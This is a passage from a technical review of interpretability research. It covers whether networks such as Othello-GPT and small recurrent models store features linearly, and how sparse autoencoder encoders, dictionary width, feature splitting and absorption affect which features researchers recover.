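where L is the probe's loss when the right answer is the edited board and α is the size of the step. They repeated this at each layer from the fourth onwards and compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Li and colleagues concluded that the network used its representation of the board, and that this representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

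In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found a linear representation of the board by starting from individual neurons. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect "D1 is white and E2 is black" on odd-numbered moves and "D1 is black and E2 is white" on even-numbered ones. Because the players alternate, both patterns mean that D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds the player's own. This makes sense for a network that predicts moves for both sides, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player, not on their colour.

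Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the current player and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

c = m × p

This is XOR written with plus and minus signs. No weighted sum of m and p gives c, but a few ReLUs can compute it. Nanda speculated that the nonlinear probe had learned to combine m and p in this way. The idea fits another of his results. When he trained a linear probe for black and white on only odd-numbered or only even-numbered moves, which holds p fixed, it was nearly perfect, and it worked reasonably well on the other moves once he reversed its answers.

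Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, followed this up with linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty". These are the error rates at the best layer:

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
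| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tried | 0.4% |

The random baseline is less helpful. A linear probe on an untrained network was right at most 37% of the time, which is worse than always answering "empty" (right about half the time), so something probably went wrong in training that probe.

The interventions are much better evidence. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per position, against 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. Removing a disc left 0.02 errors, against 0.11 for the gradient method. The network's components provide further evidence. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. When someone has played on a square, the first layer's heads write a vector nearly opposite to the probe's direction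 for "empty", with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study, also found that linear edits to the board representation at certain layers, about halfway through the network, changed the predicted moves.

### What each probe had right

The nonlinear probe showed that one can decode the board from the activations, and edits based on the probe showed that the network uses this information. Neither result showed how the network stores the board. Suppose the probe computes a piece's color by multiplying m, which represents whether the piece is "mine" or "yours", by p, which represents whose turn it is. Its gradient then runs partly along the direction for m, with a sign that depends on p. Using the probe to edit whether a piece is black would therefore change whether the network represents it as "mine", and the network would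 respond correctly even if it had no feature for black.

The failure of the linear probe for black and white also correctly showed that no single direction represents black on every turn, but it was a mistake to infer that the board had no simple linear representation. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", since the colours seem obvious to a person looking at the board.

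They also point out that the choice between the two readings can depend on how one defines the property. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The later layers can help decide between these descriptions. Newton's law uses the squared distance, so if the network feeds this value directly into the law, there is no reason to say that it decodes a distance.

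The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks represent features as directions. Nanda reports hearing that, before the result, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original Othello paper, had expected a truly nonlinear one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) calls the exchange perhaps the strongest evidence yet for the hypothesis, because the hypothesis had led to a prediction that went against the evidence available at the time. This does support the hypothesis, but the result comes from one small network trained on one board game.

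### Storing position as size

Networks do sometimes store information nonlinearly. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studied gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time into a single vector, the state. At each step, *gates* control how much of each number in the state the new token overwrites. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. Their states had between 48 and 1,024 numbers, and even the smallest networks repeated 95% of sequences without a mistake.

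Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own set of directions in the network's state. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state that assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then swapped the coordinates for one or more positions between two sequences and checked whether the network repeated the expected mixture of the two. The swap worked only in the largest networks. Their second guess, that the state stored pairs of neighbouring tokens, still did not explain the two smallest sizes.

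The gates supplied the clue. In the largest networks, different gates closed sharply at different positions. In the small ones, all of them closed gradually together, so each new token entered the state on a smaller scale than the last. With scales of 1, 0.4 and 0.16, for example, the state for the tokens b, d, a would be

h = b + 0.4d + 0.16a

where each letter stands for that token's direction. A token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and only its size shows its position. Now consider whether d is the *second* token. The total amount of d is 0.4, 0.56, 1.4 or 1.56 if it is, depending on whether d also occurs first or third, and 0, 0.16, 1 or 1.16 if it isn't. No single cut-off separates these two lists.

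The network reads such a state by peeling it. Its output layer picks out the strongest token, which it then receives back as its next input. It subtracts that token's contribution, which leaves the next token as the strongest. Csordás and colleagues therefore call these "onion" representations. To test the idea, they replaced the token at a chosen position by adding the difference between the new and old tokens' directions, multiplied by a scale for that position. They learned both the directions and the scales from data. The table gives the percentage of edited sequences that the networks repeated correctly:

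| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap directions for single tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Swap directions for pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion edit | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The onion edit's accuracy dropped to 21% when the two numbers that control the scaling were fixed at 1. Csordás and colleagues also checked whether the swapping method was too weak for small states by training networks that didn't receive their own output back and so couldn't peel. In these networks, at size 64, swapping pairs worked 95% of the time, while the onion edit worked 41% of the time.

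Comparing ordinary probes would not have revealed the onion representations. At size 64, a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences and a probe with a hidden layer only 4%. A probe that identified the strongest token, subtracted it and repeated recovered 97%. Besides having extra capacity, this probe used the network's own procedure. But its success alone would prove little, because it also scored 100% on the largest networks, where swapping directions worked perfectly. The evidence for onion representations in the small networks is that the linear methods failed there while the onion edit changed the output as predicted.

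Using sizes reduced the number of directions the small networks needed. If each combination of token and position had its own direction, nearly 300 directions would have to share 64 dimensions, whereas an onion needs only 30. Csordás and colleagues caution that onions suit sequences read back in order and cannot serve as general storage. They suspect transformers could learn something similar, but did not test any.

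### Several dimensions, still linear

A feature can need more than one direction without being nonlinear in this sense. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, an example that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives for periodic concepts in general. If the seven days are evenly spaced, day k sits at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

in some plane of the activations. One weighted sum flattens the circle onto a line, so it can't keep every day next to both of its neighbours. Along the direction that points to Tuesday, for example, Monday and Wednesday give the same value. Two weighted sums give both coordinates and therefore the day. A linear probe can even pick out Tuesday alone. Along the direction that points to Tuesday, Tuesday scores 1 and its neighbours, about 51 degrees away, score 0.62, so a cut-off of 0.8 works. Moving on by one day is a rotation,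 which is also a linear operation.

Csordás and colleagues separate two claims that are both often called the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that features are directions, and the second is that each feature needs only one direction. The circle contradicts the second claim. Onion representations contradict the first, which Csordás and colleagues, following Olah, treat as more important. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

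A linear probe may fail even on features that a network stores along directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear *representation*, where the activation is a sum of feature directions, from linear *accessibility*, where a linear reader can recover the features, and proves a gap between what linear and nonlinear decoding can achieve. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows why. Suppose each feature is either fully on or fully off. Along the first feature's direction, the activation is 0 when every feature is off and +1 when only the first is on. When the first, third and fourth are on, it is 1 + 2cos(144°), or about −0.62. No linear cut-off for the first feature can be right in all three cases, because 0 lies between the two values that should count as "on". A nonlinear reader could still recover the feature, because the 32 possible combinations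 all give different activations, except that having all five on gives the same activation as having all five off. A nonlinear probe can therefore succeed by removing interference, without the network storing anything nonlinearly or the probe building a new property out of simpler ones.

### Pretrained language models

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (August 2025) that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. A causal variable here is a quantity in a proposed algorithm that one can set inside the network to change its output as the algorithm predicts. Othello-GPT and the recurrent networks are not counterexamples, because they are small networks, each trained for a single task.

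The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it seems. Geiger and colleagues note that the work they cite on language models, from arithmetic to truthfulness, assumes that linear transformations can identify the relevant variables if they are there at all. Methods built on that assumption would not have found an onion representation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* also points out that evidence that a model represents one feature linearly doesn't show that it represents another that way. But if we test arbitrary nonlinear maps instead, a flexible enough map can make an intervention succeed too easily.

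*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" that transformers encode all features as clean, separate directions, but accepts that directions approximate many features well. It argues this partly on the grounds that some features lie on curved surfaces. That is evidence against one direction per feature, but as the circle shows, a linear probe may still be able to read such features. The survey also lists a possible counterexample in a pretrained language model, a representation of the token "an" in GPT-2 Large that it classes as "centroid affinity" rather than linear. This case would contradict Geiger and colleagues only if intervening on that representation changed the model's later predictions in the way its supposed meaning requires.

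## Do sparse autoencoders use operations that the network lacks?

A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a combination of a few of its thousands of directions. Its encoder computes which directions to use, and how much of each, in one quick pass, whereas older methods refine their estimates over many rounds. The slower methods can recover features that the quick pass misses, but they may also recover features that the network itself cannot read.

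### From an activation back to its features

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features, along directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

At most two features are active at once. If the first has a value of 1 and the second a value of 0.6, the activation is

h = d₁ + 0.6d₂ = (0.7, 0.52)

Measuring h along the three directions gives 0.7, 0.1 and −0.8. A ReLU correctly turns the last number into 0. The other two are too low because d₁ and d₂ point partly away from each other and so partly cancel.

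*Matching pursuit* corrects these values iteratively. It finds the direction that fits h best, subtracts that direction's contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. Here it first subtracts 0.7d₁, which leaves (0, 0.52). Now d₂ fits best, with a value of 0.45. Subtracting 0.45d₂ makes d₁ the best fit again, which adds 0.225 to its value. After six steps the values are 0.98 and 0.59, and further steps bring them closer to 1 and 0.6.

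A single encoder pass of the form ReLU(Wh + c) cannot do this, because it applies the same weights to every activation and the correct weights depend on which other feature is active. If h = (p, q), the first feature's value is p + 0.58q when it is active with the second feature, and p − 0.58q when it is active with the third.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues mostly studied one with 4,096 directions, for a layer of 512 neurons. If ten directions are active, there are about 4 × 10²⁹ possible sets. Finding the sparsest exact answer is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Iterative methods avoid the full search, either by choosing the direction that looks best at each step or by solving an easier problem, such as minimizing the sum of the values instead of the number of active directions.

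### The worry that a method is too strong

Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods before settling on the SAE. They wanted a method that could train on 8 billion activations, and they worried that an iterative method could recover features "which the model itself cannot access". They argued that the network certainly doesn't solve an NP-hard problem at every layer, whereas an SAE encoder has nearly the same design as a transformer's feed-forward layer and should be about as good at recovering features. Anthropic's May 2023 update had already favoured SAEs for this reason, although it described them as more fragile and more sensitive to training settings than full dictionary learning.

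The argument from NP-hardness is weaker than it seems, because practical iterative methods don't solve the NP-hard problem either. A step of matching pursuit consists of weighted sums, a comparison and a subtraction, and a network with dozens of layers could perform several such steps. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that transformers can perform iterative sparse recovery, and concludes that language models could store features too densely for ordinary SAEs to find. The small recurrent networks with "onion" representations already iterate like this, although they take one time step for each token.

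Transformers can iterate, but this doesn't show that trained ones do, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative. The layer the activations come from also matters, because if only three layers remain before the output, a method that takes 32 rounds is probably doing more with the activations than the network does.

A weak encoder guarantees that a neuron in the next layer could detect any feature the encoder detects, because doing so takes only one weighted sum and a ReLU. It does not guarantee that any neuron does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that suitable one-layer networks with random weights make the AND of every pair of inputs linearly readable, even though they were not trained to compute or use any of these ANDs.

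### How many dimensions each method needs

Suppose a layer stores m features, of which at most k are active at once. With a suitable dictionary, iterative sparse recovery needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that a linear readout needs nearly k² log m.

The k² comes from interference. Suppose every feature has a value of at most 1 and any two directions overlap by at most μ. The k active features can then disturb a reading by up to kμ, so keeping the error below ε requires an overlap of about ε/k. Random directions achieve an overlap of μ in roughly (log m)/μ² dimensions, and putting μ = ε/k into this gives

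d ≈ k² log m / ε²

The paper also proves that no arrangement of directions and readers does much better.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the formulas to estimate how many dimensions each method needs for a million features with 100 active at once. Sparse recovery needs about 920, and a linear reader needs about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096, so it would be able to hold features that no linear reader can extract. But both formulas hold only up to unknown constant factors, which the calculation sets to 1. The calculation therefore shows that the gap is large, but not where a real model lies relative to it.

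The k² is also a worst case, in which all the overlaps push a reading the same way. Overlaps usually have mixed signs and partly cancel. Vompa proves that for random directions and any fixed set of active features, about k log m dimensions are enough for a linear reader to succeed with high probability. Without noise, the condition is

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

where δ is the accepted chance that any reading is off by ε or more. With a million features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 active features. On typical inputs, then, a one-pass encoder might miss much less than the worst case suggests, provided that the model's directions resemble random ones.

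Adding a ReLU to a linear reader doesn't change the worst case for deciding whether a feature is on. As *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* points out, any increasing function of a weighted sum still separates "on" from "off" with a single cut-off. A ReLU does improve the estimates of a feature's value. In Shi and colleagues' example, two features are stored in opposite directions of one dimension. If the first has a value of 0.8 and the second is off, a linear reader for the second gives −0.8, which a ReLU corrects to 0. As the features become sparser, two ReLUs, one for each feature, approach perfect recovery, whereas any linear reader leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

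### Shrinkage and the later encoders

The original SAE has trouble with values for another reason. Its training loss is the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus λ times the sum of the latents. Suppose a single feature of value a is present and the latent z already has the right direction. Training then minimises

(a − z)² + λz

and the minimum is at z = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the latent's value is 0.9. The penalty is there to keep most latents at zero, but it also lowers the ones that should be active, an effect called *shrinkage*.

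Interference makes this worse. A latent's *score* s is its weighted sum before the nonlinearity. Overlapping features can give the latent for an absent feature a small positive score, which a plain ReLU lets through. Lowering the encoder's constant offset removes these false positives, but it also lowers every true value by the same amount. Later encoders therefore compute whether a latent is active separately from how active it is. The table uses a threshold of 0.5.

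| Encoder | Value of the latent | s = 0.49 | s = 0.51 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | s if positive, otherwise 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| ReLU shifted by 0.5 | s − 0.5 if positive, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| JumpReLU | s if above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| Gated | ReLU of one score if a second score is positive, otherwise 0 | depends on the second score | depends on the second score | depends on the second score |
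| TopK | s if among the K highest scores, otherwise 0 | depends on other latents | depends on other latents | depends on other latents |

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced the gated encoder in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They removed the shrinkage by applying the penalty only to the score that decides whether a latent is active. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents to reconstruct activations similarly well. In their standard design, a latent's two scores use the same direction and differ only in scale and offset, which makes the gated encoder equivalent to a JumpReLU. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU encoders directly. On Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, the resulting SAEs reconstructed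 activations more accurately than gated SAEs at the same sparsity, and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs.

A JumpReLU doesn't let a latent detect anything that a shifted ReLU can't, because both are active on exactly the same inputs, those with s above 0.5. Neither can be active for XOR alone, since both apply one cut-off to one weighted sum. A gated encoder whose two scores have different directions could do more, because it would be active only where both scores are positive, which is an AND. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues tried this version and found it slightly worse.

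The gate seems to help mainly by leading training to a better dictionary of directions. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues took an ordinary SAE, froze its directions and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent. This corrected the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the gated SAE's improvement, so the rest must come from better directions.

### How foreign is a jump?

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the earlier version of the same paper, warned about the discontinuity in the gated encoder's step function. It found no evidence of overfitting, either on activations held out from training or in manual inspection of latents. In the later version, raters who didn't know which SAE each latent came from judged 342 latents. They scored the gated ones 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference too small to rule out chance.

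Neither check addresses the worry very directly. The held-out activations come from the same network, so an encoder that extracts a property the network never uses will extract it there too. A person may also find that property easy to name. The authors acknowledged that they had not tested whether the latents correspond to causally important intermediate steps in the model's computation.

In any case, the model's lack of step functions is only a difference of degree. Two ReLUs can imitate a step at 0.5:

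step(x) ≈ ReLU(k(x − 0.5)) − ReLU(k(x − 0.5) − 1)

This function is 0 up to x = 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5 + 1/k and stays there. The rise is 0.1 wide for k = 10 and 0.001 wide for k = 1,000. Adding ReLU(x − 0.5) to half of this function gives an approximate JumpReLU. At x = 0.51, the approximation equals 0.06 for k = 10 and exactly 0.51 for k = 1,000.

Approximating a step with a steep ramp requires large weights. With a slope of k = 1,000, a disturbance of 0.001 near the threshold can switch the step fully on. A small change in the threshold usually doesn't change the output, so the true derivative doesn't show where to put the threshold. During training, *Jumping Ahead* therefore substitutes the derivative of such a ramp, 0.001 wide, with activations scaled to a mean square of 1.

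How steep the ramp has to be depends on which scores occur. If a latent's scores are always below 0.4 or above 0.6, a ramp with k = 5 across the gap gives the same results as a jump, and the network could easily make the same distinction with ordinary weights. If many scores are close to 0.5, the jump separates activations that the network probably processes in almost the same way, so the on–off feature is partly a product of the encoder.

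### What a jump does to attribution

Discontinuities also make it harder to trace what made a latent active. The *integrated gradients* method moves an input gradually from one value to another and adds up the output's derivative along the way. For a continuous function, the total equals the change in the output.

When the input to a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 moves from 0.4 to 0.6, the output goes from 0 to 0.6. The derivative is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so integrating it gives only 0.1. The missing 0.5 is the height of the jump, which the integral leaves out no matter how many points are taken along the path.

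*Attribution patching*, which takes less compute, estimates the change in the output by multiplying the change in the input by the derivative at the starting point. When the input rises from 0.4, it predicts no change in the output. When the input falls from 0.6, it predicts a fall of 0.2, but the true fall is 0.6. Changing the input and running the encoder again gives the right answer in both directions, but requires a separate run for each change.

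Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes integrated gradients correct in principle. But a ramp 0.001 wide covers only one two-hundredth of the path from 0.4 to 0.6, so a calculation with 20 evenly spaced points will usually miss it. Iterative methods make circuits harder to trace through the weights, because they have no simple formula for how each latent depends on the activation. An SAE encoder makes this dependence explicit, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues note.

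### Encoders that are too weak

Other researchers have the opposite worry, that the standard encoder is too weak. The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the latents that a one-pass encoder produces and the best sparse latents for the same activation. Amortisation here means spreading the work of inference over all inputs by training one encoder in advance, instead of solving for each input separately. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal answer for every activation.

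O'Neill and colleagues proved that the usual encoder always leaves some gap when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features may be active together. As the three directions illustrated, all the scores are weighted sums of the same few numbers, so they can't vary as freely as the true values do. The proof doesn't establish how large the gap is. In experiments on activations from GPT-2, O'Neill and colleagues found that encoders with extra hidden layers gave *more* interpretable latents than the standard encoder.

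This result favors more expressive encoders only if the goal is interpretability. A latent can be easy to interpret because the encoder has computed a sensible property that the network never computes, which is what Bricken and colleagues worried about.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used artificial data in which certain features occurred together in the test but never during training. FISTA, an iterative method that starts afresh on each activation, handled these new combinations well when given the true dictionary. A classifier trained on its output was about 97% accurate in predicting whether one chosen feature was above 0.5. SAEs did much worse, even with more training data.

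Many of the directions in the SAE's dictionary were wrong, and no method of inference can find the right features from the wrong directions. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA, recovery barely improved, which suggests that the encoder's having learned which features usually go together explains little of the poor recovery. Using FISTA while learning the dictionary worked well for up to about 500 features, where it reached 92% on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With 5,000 features, it also failed to learn a good dictionary.

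The encoder still matters, because an SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together. Most of the gated SAE's gain also came from better directions. In both cases, a better way of computing the latents helped mainly when it was used during training, where it could influence the dictionary.

The differences are small on real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues applied each method to activations from Gemma 2 2B, then trained classifiers on the outputs for eight text datasets. Average accuracy was 95.8% with iterative dictionary learning, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with the raw activations. None of these tests involved new combinations of concepts. As with any probe, higher accuracy can't show that the iterative method found features the model uses.

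Vompa's comparison does involve each model's later layers. Vompa replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much the model's loss rose, which indicates how much useful information the reconstructions lost. The models were Qwen3-4B, which processes text, and CLIP, which processes images. *Iterative hard thresholding* corrects all the latents in each round and keeps the highest ones.

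| Encoder | Rounds of refinement | Rise in loss, Qwen3-4B | Rise in loss, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| Iterative hard thresholding | 4 | 0.098 | 0.029 |
| Iterative hard thresholding | 16 | 0.132 | 0.026 |
| Matching pursuit | 32 | 0.041 | 0.020 |

Matching pursuit was best on both models, but more rounds of hard thresholding made results worse on the text model. Vompa attributes this to the few very large latents in language-model activations, which matching pursuit can subtract before finding smaller ones. More computation is therefore not enough unless the method suits the activations. The lower loss shows that matching pursuit preserved more of the information that the later layers use. It doesn't show that those layers use the individual latents, because any accurate reconstruction would pass this test, whatever directions it was built from.

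### Each encoder assumes a geometry

*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the region of activations in which a latent can be active, to find out which arrangements of concepts each encoder can handle. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For TopK, it is a wedge, because a latent has to outscore other latents to be active.

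If activations form three clusters along a line, at −1, 0 and 1, a ReLU latent can isolate either of the outer clusters, but no single cut-off isolates the middle one. In Hindupur and colleagues' experiments with artificial clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had no latent that matched a concept like the middle cluster well. TopK SAEs allow the same number of active latents for every input, so they reconstructed concepts poorly when those concepts needed more dimensions than the number of latents allowed.

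Their alternative, SpaDE, gives each latent a reference point and scores the latent by how close the activation is to that point. It then compares all the scores and sets the lower ones to zero. A latent with its reference point at 0 can isolate the middle cluster, and the number of active latents can vary from input to input. SpaDE matched the difficult clusters much better than the other SAEs did.

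The operation that makes this possible is the comparison, not the distance. Written out, the negative squared distance from activation x to reference point w is

−‖x − w‖² = 2w·x − ‖w‖² − ‖x‖²

The last term is the same for every latent, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. The other terms form an ordinary weighted sum with a constant offset. But neurons in a standard feed-forward layer don't compete with each other in this way, so the "too strong" worry also applies to SpaDE and TopK.

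No single neuron in the next layer could isolate the middle cluster, since a neuron also applies one cut-off to one weighted sum. Three neurons together could, because ReLU(x + 1) − 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) is 1 at the middle cluster and 0 at the other two. Whether a given network combines neurons this way depends on its later weights, which neither SpaDE nor a ReLU encoder uses to reconstruct a layer's activations.

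## What do wide dictionaries find that the model does not use?

The *width* of a dictionary is its number of directions. Researchers make dictionaries much wider than the activations they describe, to capture features stored in superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from one to 256 times the number of neurons in the layer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. But a wide enough dictionary can describe any set of activations.

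Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case in a footnote. An infinitely wide SAE with only one latent active at a time can have a direction for every possible activation. It would then reconstruct everything perfectly and be as sparse as possible, but its latents would only be a list of activations, and it would do equally well on random numbers.

No real dictionary comes close to listing a whole space of activations. If activations were spread evenly over all directions of a 100-dimensional space, capturing 90% of their variance with one latent active at a time would take roughly 10⁵⁰ latents. Even with 16 million latents, replacing GPT-4's activations with their reconstructions raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. But real activations don't fill their space evenly, and where they lie along a curve or form clusters, a practical number of latents can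 list them.

### From furriness to fat giraffes

A hypothetical model draws any animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers summarise the request in fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from these variables using only geometry, so when a user asks for a giraffe, they don't use the word "giraffe".

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on the later layers, using requests for a thousand different animals. The SAE could need fifty active latents to describe an activation by the fifty variables, but only one to describe it as "giraffe", so the penalty on active latents favours a latent for each animal. A still wider dictionary has room for a "fat giraffe" latent as well. The researcher might conclude that the later layers store thousands of animals in superposition, when they only store fifty numbers.

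The two descriptions lead to different predictions. If someone sets the fifty variables to suit a unicorn, the model draws one, even if its training data contained no unicorns. Someone who had only the list of known animals would have no reason to expect this.

Unlike this model, a language model performs many tasks, only a few of them at a time, and all the tasks have to share one dictionary. If a model had 100 tasks like drawing animals, describing each with its fifty variables would take 5,000 latents, whereas having a latent for each of a thousand specific cases per task would take 100,000. A dictionary with 16,000 latents has to use something closer to the variables, at least for most tasks. This is a good reason to think SAEs on language models are less misleading than the example suggests. The argument is weaker for very wide dictionaries, since one with 131,072 latents, the widest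 Bricken and colleagues tried, would have room for every case.

### Features of the activations or features of the model

*Features of the activations* describe the statistical structure of one layer's activations as compactly as possible. *Features of the model* are the quantities that the model's computation uses, and they would give the simplest diagram of its causes and effects. An SAE learns only from the activations, so nothing in its training favors the model's features where the two kinds differ. They can differ in at least four ways.

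The activations can contain patterns that come from the data. Suppose a network adds two inputs, x and y, and y equals x² in every example. The activations then lie on a parabola, and a wide dictionary can have a latent for each stretch of it. The network would compute x + y the same way if the points were scattered over the whole plane.

A dictionary can also divide a curve in the wrong places. An SAE might cover a curve in ten dimensions with 500 latents, one for each short segment. The model might cover the same curve with 100 directions, placed close together where later layers need precision and farther apart elsewhere. The shape of the curve doesn't show where later layers need that precision.

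Combinations are a further problem. Suppose a layer stores colour and shape separately, with a direction of length 1 for each value, all at right angles, and later layers read the two properties independently. A red square is then

h = red + square

and has length √2. With separate latents for red and for square, two latents are active and their values add up to 2. With one latent for "red square", a single latent is active and its value is only √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the one with "red square". For two colours and two shapes, each dictionary needs four latents. For ten colours and ten shapes, separate latents take 20 and combined ones take 100, so only a fairly wide dictionary can have them all.

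A researcher could compare averages, as with the linear probe that detected red triangles, and notice that these activations are sums of a colour and a shape, but that wouldn't settle which description matches the model. A later neuron that computes ReLU(red + square − 1) responds only to red squares, so a network made of such neurons would use the combinations, even with the same activations at this layer.

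Finally, a network may need several neurons to compute one quantity, and their joint activity contains much more than that quantity. This small network computes x² for whole numbers from 0 to 3, using three neurons:

x² = ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(x − 2)

| x | Activations of the three neurons | Output | Active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | none |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | "x is 1" |
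| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | "x is 2" |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | "x is 3" |

An SAE with three latents can reconstruct these activations without error, using the last three activations in the table as its directions. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the neurons, its latents are ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂), ReLU(h₂ − 2h₃) and ReLU(h₃), and at most one is active at a time. All three are easy to name. But the network computes its output from just one weighted sum of the neurons, with weights 1, 2 and 2, rather than treating 1, 2 and 3 as separate cases. For example, adding (2, −1, 0) to the activations leaves the output unchanged.

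Here the output weights clearly show which sum matters. In a layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, many functions share each neuron, so their weights are much harder to separate. A dictionary for that layer could contain many latents that seem to make sense and are each related to some function, but not contain the values that the functions pass on.

A dictionary hasn't found the model's features by itself if a researcher has to study the later layers to find out how to combine its latents. One could object that a dictionary can divide things differently from the model and still be correct. "Red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so adding up their effects recovers the effect of red, and people may also prefer different levels of detail for different purposes. But this defence also applies to the network's raw neurons, since they reproduce the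 activations exactly and every feature stored along a direction is some combination of them.

The dictionary can add a set of parts that people understand. Knowing that a model represents red squares is far more informative than a list of neuron values, even without knowing whether the model uses one feature or two. The disagreement is therefore partly about the purpose of a dictionary. A latent for red squares is good for finding out which information a layer contains, but it may be the wrong part for tracing how the model computes its output.

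Another reply is that training on text prediction pushes a language model to learn most patterns that help with prediction, so the patterns in its activations may mostly be ones it has learned. This seems plausible for common patterns. It doesn't address the case of squares and circles, where the model has learned both properties and the dictionary merges them.

Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models consist of features or features are only a convenient description after the fact. They also see an advantage in not using a feature's effects during training, because those effects can then serve as an independent check.

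### Splitting and absorption

In real dictionaries, a property with one latent in a narrow dictionary can have several in a wider one, which is called *feature splitting*. A latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports separate latents for tokens that begin with a lowercase and an uppercase L. The researchers don't consider this a problem in itself, because both latents are easy to recognise and either level of detail may be useful. But the number of latents for a property then depends on the dictionary's width as well as on how the model represents the property.

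*Absorption* is more misleading. It occurs when one property always accompanies another, as "starts with S" accompanies the word "short". A dictionary can represent "short" with one active latent instead of two by adding the S direction to the latent for "short" and leaving the general S latent off. The general latent then detects words that start with S, except some that have their own latents.

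Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features at right angles. The first was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them all. They then allowed the second feature to occur only together with the first. A faithful dictionary would now average 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active latents for this pair. The SAE instead learned to turn off the first latent whenever the second was active, which lowers the average to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 with no loss of accuracy.

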